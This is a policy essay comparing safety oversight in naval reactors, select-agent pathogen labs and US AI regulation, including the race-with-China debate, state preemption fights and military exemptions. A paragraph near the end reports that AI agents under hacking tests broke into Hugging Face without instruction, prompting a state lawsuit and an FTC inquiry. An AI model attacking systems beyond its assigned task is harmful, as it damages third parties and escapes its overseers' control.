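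NAVSEA counts 16 American submarines lost outside combat between the start of the First World War and 1963. Since then the Navy has lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. *Scorpion* did not have SUBSAFE certification, because the Navy had postponed some of the required work to get it back to sea sooner. Nobody has established why it sank, so the postponed work may not have contributed to the loss.

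The comparison makes SUBSAFE look somewhat more effective than it was, because 13 of the 16 earlier losses happened by 1944, when submarines were much cruder. But the Navy lost three submarines between 1949 and 1963, and has lost only one in the more than 60 years since. Better technology probably explains part of this drop, but is unlikely to explain all of it, since *Thresher* was among the most advanced submarines in the world.

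The Navy made these changes while keeping most of the inquiry's records secret. In 2020 a federal judge ordered it to start releasing them after James Bryant, a retired submarine captain, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Secrecy did less harm here than at Hanford because the Navy could not hide the loss of a submarine and everyone aboard, and Congress held hearings.

### What outsiders have been able to check

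The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed new naval reactor designs, but only as an adviser. Other agencies have examined parts of the program. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health studied radiation protection at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, in Maine, and concluded in 1983 that the shipyard measured doses accurately. GAO spent 14 months reviewing the program's DOE sites and found in 1991 that radiation exposures were lower than at commercial nuclear plants or DOE's other facilities. NASA engineers looked for ideas they could borrow, and their *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) has a chapter on SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program.

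Checks on the harbors have become less independent. The EPA used to survey them and agreed with the Navy's results, but its latest reports date from 2005. A DOE laboratory checks at least nine sediment samples from each harbor every year, though DOE is one of the program's two parent departments. States also take samples, and Washington State publishes a joint report with the Navy's shipyard there. State and EPA officials can inspect the program's laboratories and training reactors under ordinary pollution laws.

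Injury claims from the program show why outside checks matter. The Department of Veterans Affairs decides claims from former sailors, and the Labor Department handles most claims from shipyard workers. Mueller and colleagues list 73 successful radiation claims in the program's history, all of which the Navy considers unjustified.

The Navy may well be right that the awards lack a scientific basis. More than half of these people had received less than 1 rem over their careers, a dose that the program estimates would raise a worker's chance of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.04 percent. But the program discovered in 2020 that incomplete VA data had kept 43 awards out of its table, and since 2023 it has deliberately left out new VA claims because of its view of the science. It discloses in a footnote that in 2025 alone veterans filed 1,640 claims and won 128, more than the total number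 of awards in the table.

Operators have also cheated. In 2014 a sailor at the Navy's reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, reported that someone had offered him the answers to a qualification exam. The Navy announced the cheating, and its investigation found that staff who trained new operators had been cheating for at least seven years. At least 34 sailors lost their careers over it. In 2007 the Navy removed the captain of the submarine USS *Hampton* after crew members skipped checks of the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records. Neither case caused an accident, but auditors missed the cheating in Charleston for years.

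### Why the program did better than the weapons plants

One common explanation is that the crew lives beside the reactor and depends on it for air, water and heat, so sailors have a strong reason to run it carefully. Hanford's neighbors were also exposed to the plant's risks, but they had no control over how it was run.

But living or working near a reactor is not enough to ensure safety. In January 1961, a small Army reactor in Idaho killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod out too far. That July, a reactor on the Soviet submarine K-19 lost cooling water at sea, and eight men died of radiation sickness within weeks. In 1985, a reactor on another Soviet submarine, K-431, exploded during refueling, killing ten people. The Soviet crews worked as close to their reactors as American sailors did, under even stricter secrecy.

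Stable technology has probably helped more. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* describes how Rickover insisted on simple, conservative designs and thorough testing. The Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid metal in its second nuclear submarine, then went back to pressurized water, which it has used in its ships ever since. It could therefore apply what it learned from one ship to the next. The technology still changed, though. By 2023 the program had operated reactor cores of 33 different designs, according to Seapower's *Naval Reactors Celebrates 75 Years*.

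But stable technology gives an organization time to learn from its mistakes without ensuring that it will. K-19 and K-431 used pressurized water too, and Rocky Flats worked with the same metal for years but had a second major plutonium fire twelve years after the first.

The Navy also has more to lose from a visible failure. Its nuclear ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies, and any of those governments could turn them away. No foreign government had similar power over Hanford. New Zealand has refused the ships since the 1980s, though no accident prompted it to. Japan hosts an American nuclear-powered aircraft carrier, and its foreign ministry posts the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's *U.S. Navy Report of Environmental Monitoring in Sasebo, Yokosuka, and Nakagusuku Wan* (2026). In 2008 the Navy had to tell Japan that the submarine USS *Houston* had leaked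 tiny amounts of radioactivity, some of it in Japanese ports. The leak was harmless but still made news there.

The Navy's reactor program was already strict in the 1950s, when it had access to few foreign ports, so the need for port access cannot fully explain its strictness. That need does give the Navy a reason to stay strict and to publish its monitoring results.

The most convincing explanation is that safety and military performance mostly coincide on a nuclear ship, since a submarine whose reactor fails may be stranded under the Arctic ice. Rocky Flats, by contrast, could leak waste for years and still meet its production goals. The naval program has no comparable yearly quota. It does face deadlines, as the postponed work on *Scorpion* shows, but its director has the rank, time in office and technical knowledge to resist them.

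If this is right, the program should do less well where pollution does not stop a ship from sailing. Its four DOE-owned sites on land provide some evidence of this. GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2026) reports that the program expects to spend up to $6.5 billion cleaning them up. Most of this is for taking down old buildings and training reactors, which any nuclear operator would eventually have to do, but the sites also have soil contaminated by past spills and landfills. At the Bettis laboratory in Pennsylvania, the program collects and treats rainwater to keep contamination from reaching nearby water sources.

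The program was also slow to deal with these buildings. Its officials told GAO that at the rate of spending before 2018, the work would have taken more than 100 years. The program's strictness was part of the reason, since it sometimes required workers to remove individual sources of radioactivity before demolishing a building. In 2019 it brought in DOE's cleanup office, which adjusts precautions to the hazard of each job. That office demolished the first of the old reactor facilities for about $117 million, compared with the program's estimate of $870 million, and plans to finish the rest by 2035.

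## Dangerous pathogens: security rules that also bound civilian laboratories

The Navy's reactor program applies strict rules to its own reactors, but fear of attack led Congress to impose strict rules on everyone who handled dangerous pathogens, including universities and private companies. Before 1996, no federal law required an American laboratory to register before keeping anthrax or plague bacteria. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had issued safety guidelines for genetic engineering in the 1970s. But it enforced them as a condition of its grants, so a laboratory that took no NIH money could ignore them.

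### From mail-order plague to the anthrax letters

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with white supremacist ties, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection that supplied scientists. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order. That same year a Japanese sect released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City. *Pathogen Security* lists both attacks among the events that led to new controls. A 1996 antiterrorism law required the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*.

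A laboratory that already had plague bacteria could still keep them without telling the government, as long as it never shipped any. Congress changed this after someone mailed anthrax spores to senators and news organizations in the fall of 2001, killing five people. The PATRIOT Act barred certain groups, such as people with serious criminal convictions, from handling the listed agents, and a 2002 law required every laboratory that possessed the agents to register. The FBI later concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory in Maryland, who killed himself before prosecutors charged him.

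### What a laboratory must do

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the resulting system, the Federal Select Agent Program. A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on their list, such as Ebola virus or ricin. At the end of 2024 the program covered 230 institutions. About a third were academic, 17 percent were companies and 13 percent belonged to the federal government, including the military.

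To register, an institution must describe the work and list its agents, the rooms where it will use them and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before it gets a certificate, and they can also arrive unannounced. The institution must typically renew the certificate every three years. The FBI checks each worker's records. The institution also needs permission for every shipment and for a few kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors need.

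A registered institution must also report any theft, loss or release immediately. A release includes any incident that exposes a worker, such as a bite from an infected mouse. If an institution breaks the rules, the program can stop the work by suspending or revoking its registration. The program can also refer the institution to investigators, who can seek fines. The 2002 law set the maximum fine at $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an institution.

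### Results and costs

In its annual report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program lists 196 inspections and 8,902 people with approved access. It barred 18 others, seven because they were in the country illegally and six because of a criminal conviction. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. Eight were record-keeping problems, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory, and in the ninth case the laboratory recovered the missing material.

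These figures are reassuring, but they can't show how many thefts the rules prevented. An inventory is also a weak defense against an insider, who can take a drop from a vial, grow more bacteria from it, and leave the number of vials unchanged.

The program reports that since it began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died and nobody in the general public has fallen ill because of select agent work in regulated laboratories. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died after catching plague from bacteria he studied. The program does not count his death because it had excluded that weakened strain from its rules.

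Some scientists worried that the rules would slow the research needed to defend against these diseases. *Pathogen Security* describes Casadevall and Relman's warning that slower research could leave society more vulnerable to biological attack.

Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions gave up their registrations. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, so the burden of the rules may not have been the reason.

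### A list built to stop theft

Accidents are far more common than thefts. Of the 273 releases reported in 2024, 190 happened at laboratories that had never registered with the program, typically hospital or diagnostic laboratories that unexpectedly find a select agent in a sample. These laboratories accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release, none of whom fell ill. Registration can do little to prevent such accidents because nobody knows in advance which hospital will receive the sample.

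The list also reflects what a terrorist might want. Criteria published in the Federal Register include how contagious an agent is and whether doctors can treat it, which matter for accidents too. Other criteria are how easy the agent is to produce and to alter genetically. Anthrax is in the strictest tier, for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, although it does not spread from person to person. Tuberculosis does spread between people and has infected many laboratory workers, but it is not on the list. Guarding a laboratory's tuberculosis bacteria would add little security, because someone who wanted them could get them from a patient, but better precautions in the laboratory would still protect its staff.

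Fear of theft also limits what the public can learn about accidents. The 2002 law lets agencies withhold records that would reveal which laboratories hold select agents, even when someone requests them under FOIA. The program did not release its first annual report until 13 years after it began (CDC, *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released*, 2016), and its reports give totals without naming the laboratories. By contrast, NIH (2026) makes the accident reports it receives under its own guidelines available through FOIA.

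The select agent rules do impose some safety duties. A laboratory needs a biosafety plan, regular training and a plan for responding to accidents. Since 2017 it has also had to prove that its method of killing an agent works before treating the result as harmless. In January 2024 regulators proposed more safety requirements in the Federal Register (2024), including checks on the containment of biosafety level 3 laboratories. Level 3 is the second-highest of four levels, a scale that some people want to copy for AI.

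### Live anthrax from Dugway

The 2017 rule on killing pathogens followed a failure at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army base in Utah. A laboratory there supplied dead anthrax spores to people developing detectors and diagnostic tests for American troops. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016), staff were supposed to expose the spores to gamma radiation, then incubate the sample for ten days to make sure nothing grew. If it passed, they were to issue a "death certificate" and freeze it.

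This certificate mattered because dead spores are exempt from the select agent rules, so laboratories that received them did not have to register or have the FBI check their workers.

On May 22, 2015, a private company, which PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax* describes as a commercial laboratory in Maryland, told the CDC that it had found live anthrax spores in a shipment. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), Dugway had certified 86 batches as dead since 2004. Using a new CDC method, it retested the 33 it still had and found live spores in 17. Samples from those 17 had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. GAO counts 575 shipments. Nobody could retest the other 53 batches, so the real numbers may be higher.

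The concentrations were low, and the Army concluded that the shipments posed no risk to public health. Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015) reports that officials monitored 21 people.

Investigators never found a single cause. Scientists had little data on how much radiation it takes to kill different strains and concentrations of anthrax. Laboratories can test only part of a batch because testing uses up the material, so a test can miss a few surviving spores. Damaged spores might also repair themselves later, and live spores elsewhere in the laboratory could have contaminated samples after irradiation.

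### What the reviews concluded

In its first review, in July 2015, the Pentagon mostly blamed the procedures. It concluded that staff appeared to have followed their protocols, but that the protocols for radiation doses, testing and preventing contamination were all deficient, according to Inside Defense. Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work called the shipments "a massive institutional failure," according to *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.

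In their report that December, the Army's investigators were harsher about the people in charge. They found a "culture of complacency" dating to at least 2008. Managers had blamed earlier mishaps on outsiders or played them down in reports to headquarters, and some staff had manipulated the documents used to certify that spores were dead. The investigators recommended that the Army consider holding 12 people accountable, including two former commanders of the base. They did not conclude that better conduct would have prevented the shipments, because the scientific gaps might have caused them anyway.

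Unlike Hanford, Dugway had an outside regulator that could stop its work. In August 2015 the CDC suspended the laboratory's registration after Army investigators found contamination outside its primary containment. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* notes that the Defense Department adds its own stricter rules for select agents.

None of this caught the problem earlier. Inspectors came only every two or three years, and laboratories prepared extensively for announced visits and often cut back their work. Inspectors checked the building and written procedures against the regulations but did not review how staff produced the dead spores. The Pentagon also did not require its laboratories to show that problems stayed fixed. Army Times' *Egregious safety failures at Army lab led to anthrax mistakes* (2016) describes a pattern of self-policing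 and fragmented oversight that hid failings by both laboratories and regulators.

The investigators also objected to the rule that a single living spore makes a sample a select agent. The only way to prove that no spore has survived is to test the whole batch, which uses it up. They suggested exempting amounts too small to infect anyone. But a terrorist could grow a few spores into many, so the exemption would be reasonable only if accidents were the sole concern. The biologist Richard Ebright told National Geographic (2016) that every shipment had provided a "seed stock", and he wanted a criminal investigation. Amesh Adalja, a physician who studies biological threats, thought the Pentagon's report was suitably tough.

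### The civilian accidents of 2014

Civilian laboratories had made similar mistakes a year earlier. In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical to kill them, saw no growth on a test plate after 24 hours, and sent the samples to other CDC laboratories that took weaker precautions. About a week later, a scientist noticed bacteria growing on a plate left in the incubator. Dozens of employees may have been exposed to live anthrax, though none fell ill.

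That summer the CDC also disclosed that its influenza laboratory had accidentally sent a dangerous bird flu virus to an Agriculture Department laboratory, which was expecting a milder one. The recipients discovered the mistake after their chickens died, but the CDC's leaders did not learn of it for about six weeks. In July, government scientists clearing out a storage room on NIH's campus near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus.

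The CDC, which helps run the select agent program, had also shipped anthrax without making sure it was dead, so it is hard to blame Dugway's failure on the military alone. Long delays weren't unique to the military either, since the smallpox had sat on a civilian campus for decades.

The CDC did respond faster. Within about a month of discovering the anthrax error, it published an investigation, closed the two laboratories involved and halted shipments from its high-containment laboratories. Dugway kept shipping for another ten months, even though the CDC's report had shown how a short test could miss live anthrax. Military management may have made the problem last longer. Army and Navy laboratories answered to four chains of command and used different procedures, which made it harder for them to learn from one another. But the Army published its findings, and Congress told GAO to check whether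 the Pentagon was making the recommended changes. Secrecy seems to have mattered less at Dugway than the fact that nobody was checking whether the method worked.

### Pathogen rules in 2026

The select agent rules are still in force. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, left them unchanged but banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". These are experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist drugs, and that could seriously harm society.

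*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a policy that replaces oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with a judgment about what the research could lead to. This should address the risk of accidents better, since an experiment can make an unlisted virus dangerous. A single government review board will examine borderline proposals and publish an annual report, leaving out information that could compromise national security. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

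ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected that the policy defines the banned research too broadly and will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports these criticisms and says the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. An earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous work continues until agencies set up the new reviews.

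In August, NIH proposed broader safety rules in its *Request for Comment* (2026). They would cover all laboratory research with biohazards, not just genetic engineering, and would apply to privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money. The public could comment until October 19.

Both policies still apply only to organizations that take federal funding, so a company can avoid them by taking none. The administration acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new law. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in a new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and calls for Congress to extend the screening to everyone.

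## The race with China as an argument against civilian AI rules

Fear of China has often discouraged regulation in American AI policy, whereas fear of terrorists led Congress to regulate every laboratory that kept anthrax, including private ones. Officials and companies have argued that AI safety rules would slow American developers and let China overtake them. They make this argument in public, without relying on secrecy or a defense exemption.

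### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* is about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human. He expects superintelligence to do the work of a billion scientists, so a country that had it could complete decades of military research in a few years.

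Aschenbrenner compares the military effect of a lead in superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI began improving itself very quickly.

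Aschenbrenner also thinks China could catch up. Data centers need enormous amounts of power, and in a decade China built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. China could also steal American methods or a finished model, and then move faster by taking less care. He has little hope for a treaty, because each side would fear that the other was about to break it.

Aschenbrenner still takes safety seriously. He wants the United States to have a long lead partly so that it can afford to slow down. A country two years ahead could slow down for six months to make sure it could control its AI, but one only two months ahead would almost certainly keep going. He also wants much tighter security at AI companies. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner proposed that the government take over the leading ones. A critical response in Lawfare pointed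 out that he had a financial interest in being believed, since he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his forecasts.

Politicians have mostly used the half of this argument that favors speed. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

### What the companies asked for

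In February 2025 the White House's science office asked for ideas for a national AI plan. It received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

In its submission, OpenAI (2025) described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and OpenAI argued that such laws would help China, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It proposed that AI companies cooperate voluntarily with federal testing and that the government, in return, protect them from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had already vetoed. Most state bills never become law, and OpenAI did not estimate how long any of them would delay a model.

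Companies also used the race to argue for things that had little to do with safety rules. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) describes how OpenAI sought protection for training its models on copyrighted work. The company argued that Chinese developers would use the material anyway, so American developers should be able to as well. TechTarget reported that Google wanted the federal government to preempt, or override, what Google called a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI.

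Other groups cited national security as a reason for more oversight, so concern about it does not settle whether AI companies should face more rules or fewer. Anthropic, another AI company, wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful model quickly. ARI (2025), an advocacy group, argued that the government should keep its AI Safety Institute because AI with advanced biological and hacking capabilities could severely harm the country.

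### From the 2023 order to the Action Plan

President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share safety test results. This requirement was itself a use of security powers, because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to write a plan for American dominance in AI, to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes this list, in which security is only one of three aims.

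The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released that July, opens with Trump calling it a "national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". But the plan justifies most of its deregulation by appealing to growth instead of security. The text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, tells agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, arguing that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It also orders a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, began under Biden, in case they "unduly burden AI innovation".

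Other measures are ideological. Under the plan, the government's standards agency, NIST, is to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. The government is also to buy advanced chatbots only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias".

When the plan identifies a specific security danger, it usually calls for more scrutiny. It asks for national security tests of AI models, biosecurity measures and research into how AI systems work. It says developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes AI hard to rely on in defense. The race with China is a general reason for the whole plan, but little of the deregulation responds to a specific threat.

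The administration's chip policy also fits badly with the idea of a race for survival. *White House Resets U.S. AI Policy* notes that in July 2025 the administration reversed itself and allowed sales of some AI chips to China. Officials argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That may be right, but if a few months' lead over China justifies giving up safety rules, it should also justify giving up some chip sales.

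### The attempts to override state laws

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a budget bill. Supporters warned that without the ban, the United States would lose the race to China. The Senate version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Construction Dive reported that Senator Ted Cruz failed to get a compromise through, and the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

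The Action Plan followed three weeks later. Andrews's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* describes it as another attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Under the plan, agencies were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI funding, but the federal government was not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. Late in the year, Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, but that failed too.

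In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. The order mentioned a race with adversaries, but its main example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. It said the ban might force AI models to give false answers, an objection that doesn't depend on competition with China.

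An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its submission that preemption would take an act of Congress. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The bill would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

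In late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, and the fight over Colorado's law had reached the courts, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has opposed every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Smith predicted that the patchwork of state laws would survive but that Congress might now pass a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

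### How long a lead lasts

Abiri argues that giving up safety rules for speed fails even as a security policy. He first shows how quickly China has caught up, citing Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. The best American model was 9.26 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and only 1.70 percent ahead in February 2025. In mathematics, the gap fell from 24.3 percent to 1.6 percent. China caught up even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and its AI companies attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China.

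DeepSeek, a Chinese company, spent about $6 million training a model that performed about as well as one of OpenAI's, though the full cost of developing it was probably much higher. New methods spread because companies release many models openly and researchers change jobs often. Abiri therefore expects any lead to last months, not decades.

Test scores can make two countries look closer than they are, because once a test becomes easy, every good model scores near the top. The figures also stop in early 2025. In December 2026, the strongest public models were still American, and the best openly released models, which were Chinese, were some months behind them.

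Abiri concedes that sacrificing safety might be rational if a year's lead gave a country a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks it would, and this is their main disagreement. Nobody has fought a war with superintelligence, so the Gulf War is about the best evidence available. But the coalition's advantage came from weapons it had already built and soldiers who knew how to use them. A country six months ahead in AI would still have to turn its designs into working equipment. Aschenbrenner answers that superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces without any new factories.

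### Whether rules cost speed

The evidence that safety rules cost little is weaker. In a trial of NIST's guide to managing AI risks, 67 percent of participating companies said it made their internal reviews more efficient, but the guide is voluntary. British financial companies that tested new products in a regulatory "sandbox" raised 15 percent more money. A sandbox is a supervised trial that often eases normal requirements, so this result is weak evidence about the cost of new rules. European investment in AI grew 80 percent in 2024, the year the EU adopted its AI Act, but most of the law's requirements had not yet taken effect.

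Abiri also points out that the FDA cut its typical drug approval time from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months by 2012. Regulators can become faster, but AI developers release new models every few months, so a ten-month wait would matter a great deal to them.

Since 2023, China has required a security assessment before a company can offer a chatbot to the public. This delayed Baidu's Ernie Bot by about six months, though later Chinese models got through in weeks, once companies knew what paperwork to submit. American companies are therefore racing against a regulated rival, but the Baidu case also shows that a new rule can delay a product by half a year.

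How much a law slows AI development depends on what the law requires. A company can publish its safety plans without delaying a model, but a license required before release could delay the model for months. When OpenAI complained about 781 bills, it treated them all as one burden.

### Whether unsafe AI weakens a country

Abiri's best argument is that unsafe AI can threaten national security. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. He argues that fighting these fakes requires regulation, such as a rule that image files carry a record of their origin. That rule would help websites recognize fakes, but it would not stop foreign propagandists from making them with models that American law does not reach.

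The case for rules is stronger for biological weapons and stolen models. An American model that can guide a small group through making a dangerous virus endangers Americans whichever country is ahead. In 2023 a hacker stole internal details of OpenAI's work, and Aschenbrenner believes that thefts like this could wipe out the American lead. A law requiring AI companies to guard their models properly would make them spend money and perhaps time, but it would help the United States win the race as he describes it.

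### A threat to one country or to everyone

Some critics accept that advanced AI could threaten human survival but object to treating it as a contest between nations. The securitization scholars Buzan and Wæver wrote about macrosecuritization, which means presenting something as a threat to a group larger than one country, such as all of humanity. In 2023 the political scientist Nathan Sears examined ten cases, including the control of atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. He found that the great powers tended not to act together when their leaders came to see a danger mainly as a national security matter.

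*Against Aschenbrenner* uses Sears's work to criticize *Situational Awareness*. It argues that the essay presents a race with China as a fact but helps to create one, because officials who believe they are in a race will act as if they are, which makes joint limits on AI less likely.

Sears's findings are less conclusive than they look. He counts a macrosecuritization as failed partly when the threat isn't dealt with, so the link between failed macrosecuritization and failure to deal with the threat is partly true by definition. Rivalry could also explain both the national security language and the lack of cooperation. For example, countries could agree to ban the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer partly because those chemicals offered no military advantage.

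Aschenbrenner argues that the United States used its lead in nuclear weapons to stop them from spreading, and should do the same with AI. But the American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, and the main treaty against the spread of these weapons dates from 1968. By then the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, and it helped write the treaty. The agreement owed at least as much to the two rivals' shared interest in preventing the spread as to the American lead.

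### Was AI really a security matter?

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025), Leicht doubted that governments were treating AI as a security matter as much as people claimed. AI contracts made up a tiny part of the American defense budget. When Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in data centers for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits. China's government seemed to treat AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers.

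Leicht suggested that several groups gained from predicting otherwise. Leading AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, and defense contractors could attract investors. Safety advocates hoped that Republicans who would never regulate AI as a consumer product might regulate it as a strategic weapon. The prediction could come true as others adjusted their proposals to fit it. Leicht joked about quickly renaming the safety institute, and three months later the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from its name.

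Some of this evidence is out of date, because the military now uses AI much more widely and Executive Order 14409 later gave the National Security Agency a role in deciding which models need testing. But Leicht's definition is still useful. He considers a technology securitized when decisions about it move from civilians to the security agencies. The race argument mostly took decisions away from civilian regulators and left them with the companies, rather than moving them to the security agencies.

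The Navy's reactors at least had a powerful director to enforce strict rules, whereas OpenAI asked for relief from state rules in return for cooperation it could end at any time.

### The law that still applies

State AI laws have so far remained in force despite the race argument. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn about such risks. It does not require a license, so a company can release a new model without state approval.

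In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. The break-in was a safety failure because nobody had told the agents to attack the company, and it was also a security breach for Hugging Face. The incident supports Abiri's view that safety and security are hard to separate.

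California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case is at an early stage and came too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could uncover internal documents, as the Vioxx cases did. The state does not need a security clearance to request them.

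The FTC is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, although the Action Plan had told officials to make sure the agency's earlier cases did not burden AI companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency demanded documents from both companies in an inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which it has had since 1938.

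Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

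## Military AI: exemptions from civilian law and the standards that replace it

California's lawsuit and the FTC's inquiry are about how AI companies build and test their products. Most laws on how organizations use AI exempt the military. Militaries have their own safety standards, some more exact than any civilian AI law, but critics doubt that the Pentagon holds AI to them.

### What the exemptions say

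The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for AI systems that could seriously harm people. Article 2(3) exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it also covers private contractors working for an army. The preamble justifies the exemption by stating that the EU's treaties leave national security to member states and that international law is a better framework for military AI.

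The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its own AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Governments that join promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty excludes national defense entirely. Governments do not have to apply it to other national security work, such as domestic intelligence, but in that work they must still respect international human rights law and their own democratic institutions.

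The United States has no comparable general law. The main rules for the federal government's own use of AI are in M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. When AI could significantly affect people's rights or safety, an agency must test it before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the staff who run it. These rules do not cover AI in national security systems, which include systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. Routine office systems, such as payroll, don't count as national security systems, so the Pentagon must follow the rules when it uses AI to help screen job applicants but not when it uses AI to help choose targets.

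### The same software in a hospital and an army

Suppose a company sells software that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor. A city hospital in France uses it, and so does the French army in its field hospitals. The EU's AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, and the EU is phasing in the rules for such uses.

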